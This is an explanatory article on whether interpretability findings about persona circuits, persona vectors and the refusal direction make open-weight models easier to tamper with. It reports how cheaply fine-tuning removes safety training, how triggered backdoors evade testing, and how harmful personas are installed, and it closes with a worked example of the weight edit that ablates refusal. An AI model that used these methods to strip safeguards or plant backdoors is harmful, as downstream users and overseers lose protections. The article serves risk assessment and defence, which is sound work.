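# Small persona circuits as an attack surface in open-weight language models

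## Open weights, personas and the parts of a language model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, can be downloaded, run and altered by anyone. Companies that release open-weight language models often train them first to act as a helpful assistant and to refuse dangerous requests. That assistant is a persona, a stable pattern of traits that makes up the character a model presents. With other training or prompts, the same network can present a flatterer or a villain. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have found that very few of a model's parts can steer its persona. In one experiment, three attention heads were enough. A persona circuit is the set of parts that causes a persona to appear. Researchers establish that these parts cause the persona by changing them and observing the model's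 behaviour.

Anyone who has a model's weights can edit them, and knowing which parts matter for a given behaviour may help them decide where to edit. They could remove the model's refusals, add a harmful persona or hide a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. People could already do much of this without that knowledge, so how worrying it is depends on how much the knowledge helps.

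A good deal of ordinary software now runs on open-weight models. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of the House select committee on China reported that American businesses, from startups to Fortune 500 companies, are increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. Their examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), a news story in The Record, lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses. The chairmen's report advocates an American alternative, but one of its observations applies to open weights from any country. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without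 disclosing where it came from.

### The residual stream and what writes into it

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector may hold hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. It passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to later layers.

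A layer has two stages, attention and a feed-forward block (often "MLP"). The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, writes them as two additions. If h is the stream that enters the layer, then

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. The notation leaves out a rescaling step, which changes the sizes of the contributions and little else. Apply the two lines layer after layer, and the final stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything that every part has added along the way. That is why a researcher can pick out a single part, ask what it contributed and take the contribution away.

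Attention heads move information between tokens. For the current token, a head computes a weight for each token it can attend to, takes the weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Software usually combines a layer's heads into one large multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues showed that the output is the same as if each head ran separately with its own output matrix. A head's vectors often have only 64 or 128 dimensions, so what it adds is limited to a subspace of at most that size within the stream's thousands of dimensions.

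The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It typically has four neurons for each dimension of the stream. Each neuron computes a single number from the token's current vector and uses it to scale a fixed list of output weights, which the block then adds to the stream. A neuron can therefore move the stream only along one direction. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats heads and neurons as the same kind of unit because both add separately to one shared space through their own output weights.

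The output matrices are the obvious place to look for someone editing a model's weights, because a head or neuron affects later layers only through its output weights. Setting those weights to zero removes its contribution on every input, while changing them gives the same computation a different effect.

A circuit is a set of such parts, and the links between them, that together produce some behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that published circuits are often incomplete and that finding the right part does not guarantee control over the behaviour, partly because other parts can take over when someone disables the first. Attackers face this difficulty as much as anyone else does.

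### Directions, steering and ablation

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often look for a direction in the stream, which is a weighted sum of its numbers that rises and falls with a trait. The simplest method, called difference in means, is to run the model on prompts that bring out the trait and on prompts that do not, record the stream at the same layer and position each time, and subtract the second group's average from the first's.

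Suppose the stream held only two numbers. Two prompts that draw out flattery give (5, 6) and (3, 4), which average to (4, 5). Two plain prompts give (2, 0) and (0, 2), which average to (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4). Dividing that by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), which is the flattery direction. The arithmetic is the same in a real model, where the stream holds thousands of numbers.

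Suppose a token's stream is (2, 1). Its score along the direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Steering means adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction while the model runs. Adding five units turns (2, 1) into (5, 5), which scores 7, and the reply should be more flattering. The best-known example is the refusal direction, which is the average stream on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) notes that adding a large positive multiple of it makes a model refuse a lot, and adding a large negative multiple effectively disables refusals. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the effect ends when the person running the model stops adding the vector.

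Ablation means switching a part off. To ablate a head, a researcher replaces its output with zeros or with its average output. To ablate a direction, she subtracts the stream's component along it. For example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1) gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero on that direction. In general, for a unit vector r, the stream h becomes h − (r · h) r. Later layers can no longer recover how flattering the token was on that scale. Hobbyists use the word "abliteration" for making this subtraction permanent by editing the weights so that they cannot write along the refusal direction.

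Barez and colleagues caution that even when such an experiment finds a direction that steers refusal, the model may also represent refusal in ways nobody has identified. An attacker who removes the direction may therefore not remove all of the refusal behaviour, and a defender who monitors only that direction may miss a change made elsewhere.

### Fine-tuning, rank and LoRA

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It turns a weight matrix W into W + ΔW, and in full fine-tuning every number in ΔW may differ from zero. The rank of ΔW is the number of independent directions someone needs to build it. A rank-one change is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. The column (0.6, 0.8) and the row (1, 2), for instance, give

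| | |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 |

where the second column is just twice the first. Whatever input this matrix receives, its output lies along (0.6, 0.8). Removing a single direction from what a matrix can write is also a rank-one change.

A low-rank change to a matrix takes much less space to store than a full one. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but 8,192 numbers can specify a rank-one change to it, and 131,072 can specify a rank-16 change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses this by freezing W and training two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The trained pair is called an adapter, and people can share it as a file separate from the model. Volkov puts the size of an adapter that strips safety training at under 100 megabytes, and anyone with a copy of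 the same model can attach it.

Both routes can end in a low-rank edit, but the editor finds the directions differently. With LoRA, the editor finds them by training on examples of the wanted behaviour, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. With the difference in means, the editor finds one direction by comparing activations, and research on circuits may narrow the search further, to particular heads or neurons.

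### Who makes the edit and who suffers from it

Discussions of tampering often conflate two situations that call for different defences. In the first, someone removes the safeguards from their own copy of a model and uses it against other people, for example to write malware or run a fraud. In the second, a redistributor alters a checkpoint (a saved set of a model's weights) and puts it online, where it harms the people who download it.

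When the owner is the attacker, detection helps little at the point of use, because the owner already knows about the edit. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can trivially disable any filter shipped with open weights, that nobody can monitor the copies centrally and that no developer can recall them. Its example of an irreversible release is OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month. A detector could still help a hosting site find and remove models stripped of their safeguards, or help researchers count them. The paper describes thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and also notes that model-hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify the ones that break their rules. A takedown makes a stripped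 model harder to find but doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded, so defence here rests mainly on making the weights harder to edit or on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

A downloader is much better placed, because she wants to know whether the model has a backdoor and can decline to run it. Open-weight models tend to pass through many people's hands, often across borders, and any of those people can introduce a backdoor. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, describe the common case, in which an attacker uploads a poisoned model and practitioners download it to fine-tune for their own purposes. The downloader can compare her copy with a copy of the original whose origin someone has verified. If no such copy exists, she has to look for signs of a backdoor in the suspect weights.

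Behavioural testing alone is a weak check against a backdoor. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. They defined the harmfulness rate as the share of 330 harmful instructions for which GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the model's response the worst of five scores. The original model's rate was 1.8%. The backdoored version's rate was 4.2% on the plain instructions, low enough that an auditor could easily approve the model, and 63.3% when the instructions contained the trigger.

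The situations can overlap. Somebody may remove a model's refusals for private use and upload the result. After it has been renamed three times, a firm may build it into a customer service bot without knowing that the refusals are gone. Nobody meant to harm the firm, but it needs to find out what it has installed as much as any other downloader does.

### What fine-tuning could already do

Fine-tuning on a few examples could remove safety behaviour before anyone had traced a persona to a handful of attention heads. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, on ten harmful questions with harmful answers. Its harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 50% after five updates to the weights, and reached 80% with a hundred examples. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than 20 cents and raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8%.

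In another experiment, more directly relevant to personas, they fine-tuned models on ten conversations that contained nothing toxic but taught the model a new name and an identity of absolute obedience. When they then addressed the model by that name, its harmfulness rate rose from 0% to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2. The same instructions to be obedient had no such effect when given to the original models as a prompt. So in 2023 it was already possible to install a harmful persona without knowing where in the network it would be stored. A milder form of this could even happen by accident. One pass of training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, raised Llama-2's rate to 16.1%.

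Larger models were no more resistant to having their safety training removed. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor for under $200, including the cost of generating the training data. Refusals fell from 744 to 5 out of 783 harmful requests, while scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, two tests of general ability, each rose by 0.01. By the following year, Volkov could remove the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and from the 8-billion-parameter version in five minutes for less than 50 cents.

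These models are old, and developers have since made modest progress on weights that resist tampering. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in tests by outside teams, and even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee give a higher figure, a few thousand dollars of computing, for a recent model from the Chinese company Zhipu. US government testers rated that model the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks. The difference in cost probably reflects the size of the newest models. Even the higher figure is very little for a criminal group, though it would deter a casual attacker.

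*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that someone could use circuit findings like its own to modify safety circuits in open weights, but concludes that this changes little because simpler weight edits and fine-tuning already dominate that threat. Barez and colleagues, however, argue that a published analysis of a refusal circuit could help attackers with access to the model write requests that never activate that circuit, and that methods for correcting facts in a model can insert false ones just as readily. For stripping refusals, the prices above favour the first view, because circuit findings can save little on a job that already costs 50 cents. The prices don't show whether a planted persona or backdoor becomes harder to notice when its maker knows which parts to change.

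### Five ways an attack can get easier

"Easier" can therefore mean several things, and five measures cover most of what attackers and defenders care about. One is the money, hardware and time that an edit takes. Fine-tuning, the baseline for comparison, already takes little of each.

Skill covers the knowledge and materials an attacker needs. Fine-tuning requires examples of the harmful behaviour, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether obtaining them is a real obstacle. Finding a refusal direction requires only two sets of prompts, with no training or harmful answers, so interpretability removed the need for those examples. But only the first attacker needs this skill, because once she has published an adapter or an altered checkpoint, others can download it.

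Damage to the model's other abilities has to be measured separately from the attack's success. The usual measure of success counts the harmful requests that the model attempts to answer, and Volkov points out that a model can score highly on it while producing gibberish. The Llama 2 experiment left the model's test scores unchanged, and a more targeted edit would have to match that result.

Visibility is how easily others can notice the edit in the model's behaviour or weights. Changing fewer numbers does not necessarily make an edit less visible, because even a small change can be obvious when compared with a trusted reference. Durability is whether the edit survives what later users do to the model, especially fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues report that later fine-tuning can easily erase backdoors that an attacker added by fine-tuning, and that scans of the model's embedding layers, which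 turn tokens into vectors, can easily find them.

How much each measure matters depends on the attacker. An owner who edits her own copy of a model cares about cost, skill and damage. She has nobody to hide the edit from, and she can quickly repeat it if it wears off. A redistributor gets one chance with each victim, and his edit has to pass inspection and then survive whatever the victim does to the model. His success therefore depends on visibility and durability.

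## How few components carry a persona

An attacker must know where a persona is located in the network to edit as little of the model as possible. Researchers first found directions in the residual stream that correspond to character traits, and later traced some of those directions to the attention heads that write them.

### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a difference-in-means direction for a character trait such as malice, humour or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A researcher writes five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other discourages it. The model answers 20 questions under every prompt,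 which produces 200 replies. The researcher then averages the residual stream at a chosen layer over all the tokens of each reply. The persona vector for that layer is the difference in means between replies with the trait and replies without it. The model writes all the replies itself, so the researcher doesn't need to supply malicious examples.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) extracted such vectors for 53 traits in two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to find out what the vectors control. They added each vector at increasing strengths while another language model rated the replies from 0 to 100 for the trait. Traits that a model already showed strongly hardly changed, including, in both models, all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented. Exaggeration, hallucination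 (making up facts) and sycophancy increased the most. Steering therefore has the most room to work on behaviour that training normally suppresses, which includes much of what an attacker would want to bring back.

Safety training can interfere with extracting a persona vector. When the system prompt asked for an evil assistant, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the replies, so there was nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues instead computed the vector in a publicly available fine-tune of the same model with weaker safeguards and added it to the original. The original's replies then had an average evil score as high as 61.6, with a standard deviation of 44.4, which means most replies were either very evil or hardly evil. When the model still refused, it had started towards harmful content in its written reasoning and then turned back. The experiment did not include random vectors of the same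 length as a control, so some of the effect may come from any disturbance to the model rather than from this particular direction.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the helpful assistant's place among the characters a model can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and give 1,200 replies per role. A judge removed the replies that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the residual stream over the rest to get a vector for each role.

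The team then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among several hundred role vectors. The leading direction was very similar in all three models. Roles such as bard and ghost were towards one end, and roles such as reviewer and consultant were towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the far end on the reviewer and consultant side.

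Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average stream when the model behaves as its default self, minus the average of the vectors for roles it played fully in character. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more willing to take on another identity. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered it said it was born in São Paulo. Models told to adopt a harmful character gave harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without the character. Steering towards the assistant significantly lowered the rate, but steering away raised it only slightly. On this evidence, the axis is more useful for defending the assistant persona than for attacking it.

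Part of the axis already exists in base models, which have not been trained as assistants. When Lu and colleagues added the axis to these models, the models described themselves as therapists or consultants more often. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise found persona vectors informative at checkpoints saved during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, for four traits including evil and sycophancy. An attacker may therefore be able to bring out characters that were in the network before anyone trained it to be helpful.

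Lu and colleagues also used the axis to hold a model in character, by putting a floor under its score. For a unit vector v along the axis and a floor τ, the stream h becomes

h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

With the same toy direction (0.6, 0.8) and a floor of 4, the stream (2, 1) scores 2, so the minimum is −2 and the stream becomes (2, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.6), which scores 4. A stream that already scores above 4 stays as it is. Applying a floor in the models cut harmful replies to the character prompts by nearly 60% without lowering results on four tests of ability. One direction per layer was enough, but the floor had to be applied at several layers at once to have a useful effect. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

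The axis measures how far a model has moved from the assistant but gives little information about which character it has moved to. The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful replies. Other choices of direction are also reasonable. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar contrast between assistant and role-play but uses it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true assistant direction. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built an assistant vector from a smaller set of roles and found that its cosine similarity to the published axis was 0.83, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Assistant vectors extracted in other languages had an average similarity to the English one of 0.92 for languages with plentiful training data but only 0.71 for those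 with little, so an intervention tuned in English may well be weaker in other languages.

### The layer where the direction turns

Izawa and colleagues wanted to know which parts of the network write a persona vector into the stream, because adding persona vectors to the stream can make the text incoherent. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-7B, already instructed to be funny, answers a question about recycling while they add more and more of the humour vector. The judge's coherence score falls from 78.3 to 0.3, and by the end the reply is mostly the word "like". Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU stayed within 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. An attacker or auditor who checks an edited model only with MMLU could miss the damage.

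The study covers two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a chronically defeatist character. The team computed persona vectors at the input and output of every attention stage and every feed-forward block, and measured the cosine similarity between vectors from different layers. The direction in the stream drifts gradually through the early layers, turns sharply after the attention stage of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and then stays nearly constant through the last layer.

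The turn might happen with any text if those layers simply mark a new phase of processing. To check, the team averaged the stream over replies to 1,000 general questions and looked for the same pattern. Llama showed no sharp change at the layer in question, but Qwen showed a faint one, so the evidence that the turn is specific to personas is clearer for Llama.

A change of direction at a layer does not prove that the layer causes the persona, so Izawa and colleagues steered the output of each attention stage and each feed-forward block separately, under neutral prompts. Steering the attention stage at the turning layer raised the trait scores a lot, while steering the feed-forward outputs had very little effect. Hallucination in Qwen was an exception and responded best at layer 19.

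### The three heads

Each of these attention stages contains about thirty heads. To find the ones responsible, Izawa and colleagues gave every head a contribution score. Write o for what head i computes before its output matrix W, and f for the difference in means between replies with and without the trait. The score is

s = ⟨ f(o) W , f(MHA) ⟩

Here f(o) W is the head's share of the persona vector, f(MHA) is the persona vector of the whole attention stage, and the brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. A head scores highly if its share is large and points in the same direction as the whole stage's vector.

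Suppose a stage has three heads and its persona vector is (3, 4):

| Head | Share of the persona vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | 3 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 21 |
| B | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 5.5 |
| C | (−0.5, 0) | −0.5 × 3 + 0 × 4 = −1.5 |
| Whole stage | (3, 4) | 25 |

The heads' scores add up to the squared length of the stage's vector, so each score is that head's share of the total. Head A accounts for most of the total here, and head C's score is slightly negative.

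In the real models, three heads stood out for all six personas. They were heads 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784 attention heads, and heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024. Izawa and colleagues call these style modulation heads. The output weights of the three Qwen heads are about 1.4 million of the model's 7.6 billion parameters. The heads were ranked by dot product, which can also be high for a head that merely writes long vectors, so the team repeated the ranking with cosine similarity, which ignores length, and the same heads came out on top.

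Each of the three heads raised the trait scores under neutral prompts when steered alone, though which was strongest depended on the persona. Heads with higher contribution scores also tended to produce larger gains, so the score can be used to find candidate heads from recorded activations, without a separate experiment on each one.

To test whether removing heads weakens a persona, Izawa and colleagues gave Qwen prompts that asked for one and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20, then also in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores dropped steeply. Zeroing randomly chosen heads caused no such drop, and neither did zeroing high-scoring heads in two layers where steering had done little. Coherence and MMLU scores held throughout. Zeroing the layer 20 heads did not lower scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Llama showed the same pattern.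 The full ablation covers heads in three layers, however, so the whole drop in trait scores should not be attributed to three heads.

Attention may matter so much for a persona because the instructions that set up the character sit at the start of the conversation, and attention has to carry them to the tokens the model is writing. *As X, Do Y* (2026) tested whether a stored vector could replace the persona text. The researchers removed the text, inserted the vector at the last token of the prompt, and measured how far the next ten tokens diverged from those the full prompt would have produced. The vector reduced the divergence only from 3.05 to 2.84. Longer replies depended on attention back to the persona's description. The researchers inserted the vector at only one token, whereas steering adds its vector at every token of the reply, which may be why steering works better.

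*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) offers a similar explanation for a single trait. In Gemma-3, the 32 heads whose activity best predicted sycophancy focused their attention on the later part of the dialogue, where the user disagrees with the model's first answer. The 32 worst predictors spread their attention more evenly.

### Steering the heads compared with steering the stream

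Adding a persona's vector to the residual stream already steers the model without any knowledge of the three heads, so the question is what an attacker gains from the extra precision. Izawa and colleagues compared five places to intervene: the stream after the feed-forward block, which is the usual choice; the stream after attention; the output of the whole attention stage; the three heads; and the three heads together with those that counteract them. At each place, they tried to bring out each of six personas under a neutral prompt and to suppress it under a prompt requesting it, for a total of twelve conditions per model.

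They scored each place by the average trait expression it could reach while the text stayed coherent:

score = average of t(c) for c from 80 to the highest coherence that all the places could reach

where t(c) is the strongest effect available with coherence at c or better. The three heads did best in 11 of the 12 conditions on Qwen and in 9 of 12 on Llama. Three rows show the range of results, with higher numbers better in each:

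| Condition | Stream after feed-forward block | Stream after attention | Attention output | Three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, bring out humour | 17.8 | 29.6 | 28.9 | 60.7 |
| Llama, suppress humour | 40.7 | 94.0 | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| Llama, bring out hallucination | 26.4 | 56.3 | 36.3 | 38.5 |

GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies. Three people who compared pairs of replies agreed with it 92.8% of the time on the trait and 91.7% on coherence. These comparisons were easy, because one reply in each pair had scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. The agreement shows that GPT-4.1-mini can tell a clear success from a clear failure, but it is weaker evidence that the model can reliably measure small differences between two places to steer.

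The exceptions on Llama all involved bringing out a harmful trait, and there the stream after attention did better than the heads. The paper also reports a more conservative version of the score, on which no intervention did much to bring out evil under a neutral prompt while keeping the model coherent. The best result from any of the five places was 3.8 on Qwen and 6.1 on Llama, while the three heads reached 40.8 and 47.1 for humour.

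Harmful traits were also harder to separate from the models' other abilities. Steering the heads usually lowered general test scores the least, but when the aim was to amplify a harmful trait, steering the stream sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful replies involve more than style, and that they come from circuits that partly overlap with those used for factual reasoning and instruction following. This makes the method less promising for an attacker who wants to implant a harmful persona, since it gives its cleanest results on humour and enthusiasm, which are benign.

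### Run-time changes and larger models

All these interventions were made while the model was running, so they would not have affected anyone who downloaded the checkpoint. Zeroing the heads' output weights would make the ablation permanent, but it would hardly count as an attack, because it only makes the model less able to take on personas. Izawa and colleagues did not store a persona in the weights of the three heads, so their results don't show how strong or coherent a stored one would be.

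The pattern of one layer and three heads also does not hold in larger models. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, the persona direction turns sharply several times, at layers that depend on the trait, and steering any of six attention stages between layers 18 and 28 brings out a persona strongly. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that passes each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, the direction never turns sharply. Steering works at three widely separated layers, and the best one varies with the trait. A head's contribution score no longer fully predicts the effect of steering that head. Both models still have individual heads that strongly influence personas, but these heads are spread over several layers, which means more searching and probably a bigger edit.

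Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models have the capacity to distribute a function more widely, but they also point to differences in architecture, and two extra models are too few to separate these explanations. Thirty billion parameters is also small compared with the largest open-weight models. Even small models don't always concentrate a behaviour in one layer. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) took a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored, and replaced its residual stream, one layer at a time, with that of the model without this fine-tuning. The behaviour weakened when the replacement was made at any of roughly nine middle layers, but survived when it was made at earlier or later ones.

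### Personality subnetworks

Other research looks for personas in the weights themselves and finds much less compact structures. In *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine which weights a model can do without while it plays a given character. They run a small set of texts in that character through the model and score each weight by its size multiplied by the average activity of the input it acts on. For each output of a matrix, they keep the highest-scoring weights and mask the rest, treating them as zero while the model runs. In the main test, they mask 60% of the weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices. The remaining weights form the personality subnetwork, and switching masks switches the persona without any training.

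Most of the tests use the Myers-Briggs types, a popular scheme that sorts people by four oppositions such as introvert and extravert. The authors acknowledge that it is not a validated psychological instrument. In Llama-2-13B, the masks for opposite poles differed by 0.75% to 1.34% on average, which is roughly 100 to 170 million of the model's 13 billion weights and about a hundred times as many as the output weights of Izawa's three heads. At 60% removal, the masks produced the intended type 43.75% of the time with one way of choosing the weights and 75% with another. The types that failed mostly differed from their neighbours on the oppositions where the masks were most alike.

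Ye and colleagues also tested which layers mattered. They masked Llama-3-8B so that it answered a questionnaire as an introverted, intuitive, feeling and perceiving type, then restored the full weights of one matrix at a time. With the mask in place, its answers favoured feeling over thinking by 17 to 3 and perceiving over judging by 15 to 4. Restoring one feed-forward matrix in an early layer narrowed the first margin to 11 to 9 and reversed the second, with judging ahead by 13 to 6. Restoring attention matrices usually changed almost nothing.

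This seems to conflict with the finding about the three attention heads, and with the finding that steering feed-forward outputs has little effect, possibly because the experiments measure different things. Izawa and colleagues steer an intact model and rate the style of its replies, while Ye and colleagues remove more than half of the network and count questionnaire answers. Both results could be true if feed-forward blocks store much of what a character is like and a few attention heads bring that character into the text, but neither team tested this.

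The subnetworks don't seem to work better than fine-tuning. On a test of recognising power-seeking answers, Llama-2-13B scored 41.0% with a persona prompt, 56.5% with the best mask and 64.0% after fine-tuning. Masking seems to harm other abilities only slightly. After the more damaging kind, Llama-3-8B fell from 0.378 to 0.362 on MMLU and from 0.675 to 0.653 on HellaSwag. But guessing scores 0.25 on MMLU, so a starting score of 0.378 left little room for a drop.

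### What it means for a few heads to control a persona

Saying that a component controls a persona can mean either that intervening on the component brings the persona out or that the persona cannot appear without it. An attacker needs the first kind of component to plant a persona and the second kind to remove a behaviour.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, tested how few components carry sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B. They wrote 948 situations that put social pressure on the model to give in out of warmth, for approval or to avoid conflict. Adding eight directions to a neutral run recovered 98% of the approval-seeking behaviour, 86% of the warm kind and 40% of the conflict-avoiding kind. Removing the same directions from a sycophantic run disrupted the output by less than 7%, because the model represents the behaviour redundantly. Attention heads were not a bottleneck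 either. None of the 96 examined was specific to approval-seeking. Warm agreement did have specialised heads, but disabling the most important of them together accounted for less than 5% of the layer's effect.

This looks much weaker than the ablation on Qwen, where trait scores fell steeply, but the two studies used different measures. Jain and colleagues measured the shift in the model's next-token predictions, relative to switching off the entire layer, while Izawa and colleagues rated whole replies. A small shift at each token might add up over a paragraph. Even so, the sycophancy result is a reason not to assume that a trait can be removed at a single point just because there is a convenient way to induce it.

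Several different vectors can also control the same trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models with vectors for general roles, such as sceptic and judge, that weren't built to target sycophancy. The best of them reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-made vector on Gemma and 98% as much on Qwen, although the role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the purpose-made one.

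The number of components that carry a persona also depends on what one counts. *DPN-LE* (2026) counted neurons whose average activity differed by more than 0.8 standard deviations between opposite poles of a personality trait. In a single layer, between 21% and 50% of neurons qualified, depending on the trait and the model. The activity of many neurons therefore varies with a persona, but most of them may not help cause it. The set of neurons also changes with the topic of conversation. *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified the neurons associated with each trait separately for 30 topics, and found that the patterns for two topics within one trait could differ as much as the patterns for two different traits.

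This variation made little difference to steering. On a personality test scored out of 10, Wei and colleagues' method, which chose neurons to suit the topic, averaged 9.59, while an earlier method with one fixed set averaged 9.43. LoRA fine-tuning scored 9.61. An attacker could apparently ignore the topic and still get most of the effect, or fine-tune and get slightly more without looking inside the model.

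Knowing which few heads carry a persona is therefore unlikely to help an attacker make the persona stronger. It might help them do less damage to the rest of the model, although the advantage in coherence shrank or vanished for the harmful traits on Llama. It might also help them make an edit that is harder to notice or lasts longer, but testing that requires putting the persona into the weights.

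## Removing refusal by editing one direction out of the weights

Refusal is the part of the assistant persona that people most want to remove, and a single direction in the residual stream controls much of it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed this in 13 open-weight chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction to the stream made the models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it made them answer harmful ones. Unlike sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B, refusal largely disappears when its direction is ablated.

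### Why one direction can matter so much

A chat model that doesn't reason in writing has to choose between refusing and complying before it produces its first word. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) places this choice at the boundary between the user's prompt and the reply. The early layers' computations about the request have to reach the later layers through the residual stream at or before that boundary. A direction there can therefore summarize much of the earlier computation, and someone can remove it without understanding that computation.

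Arditi and colleagues also found the refusal direction in base models, which have not had safety training. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites related work in which base models refused a substantial share of requests. Safety training may mostly strengthen something the model learned in pretraining, as seems true of several persona vectors.

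### The edit, worked through

To make the ablation permanent, Arditi and colleagues changed the weights. If W is a matrix that writes to the stream and r is the refusal direction as a unit vector, the edited matrix is

W′ = W − r rᵀW

The row vector rᵀW shows how strongly each input to W pushes the output along r. Multiplying the column vector r by this row gives the part of W that writes along r, which the edit subtracts.

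Take r = (0.6, 0.8), and let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Then rᵀW = (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3) = (2, 3), and the edit works out as follows:

| | W | r rᵀW | W′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 2, 1 | 1.2, 1.8 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| Second row | 1, 3 | 1.6, 2.4 | −0.6, 0.6 |

Every output of W′ is a weighted sum of its two columns, (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first column's component along r is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, and the second's is also zero, so every output of W′ has zero component along r. For the input (1, 0), the original matrix outputs (2, 1), which has a component of 2 along r. W′ outputs (0.8, −0.6), the same vector that ablating r from (2, 1) gives while a model runs.

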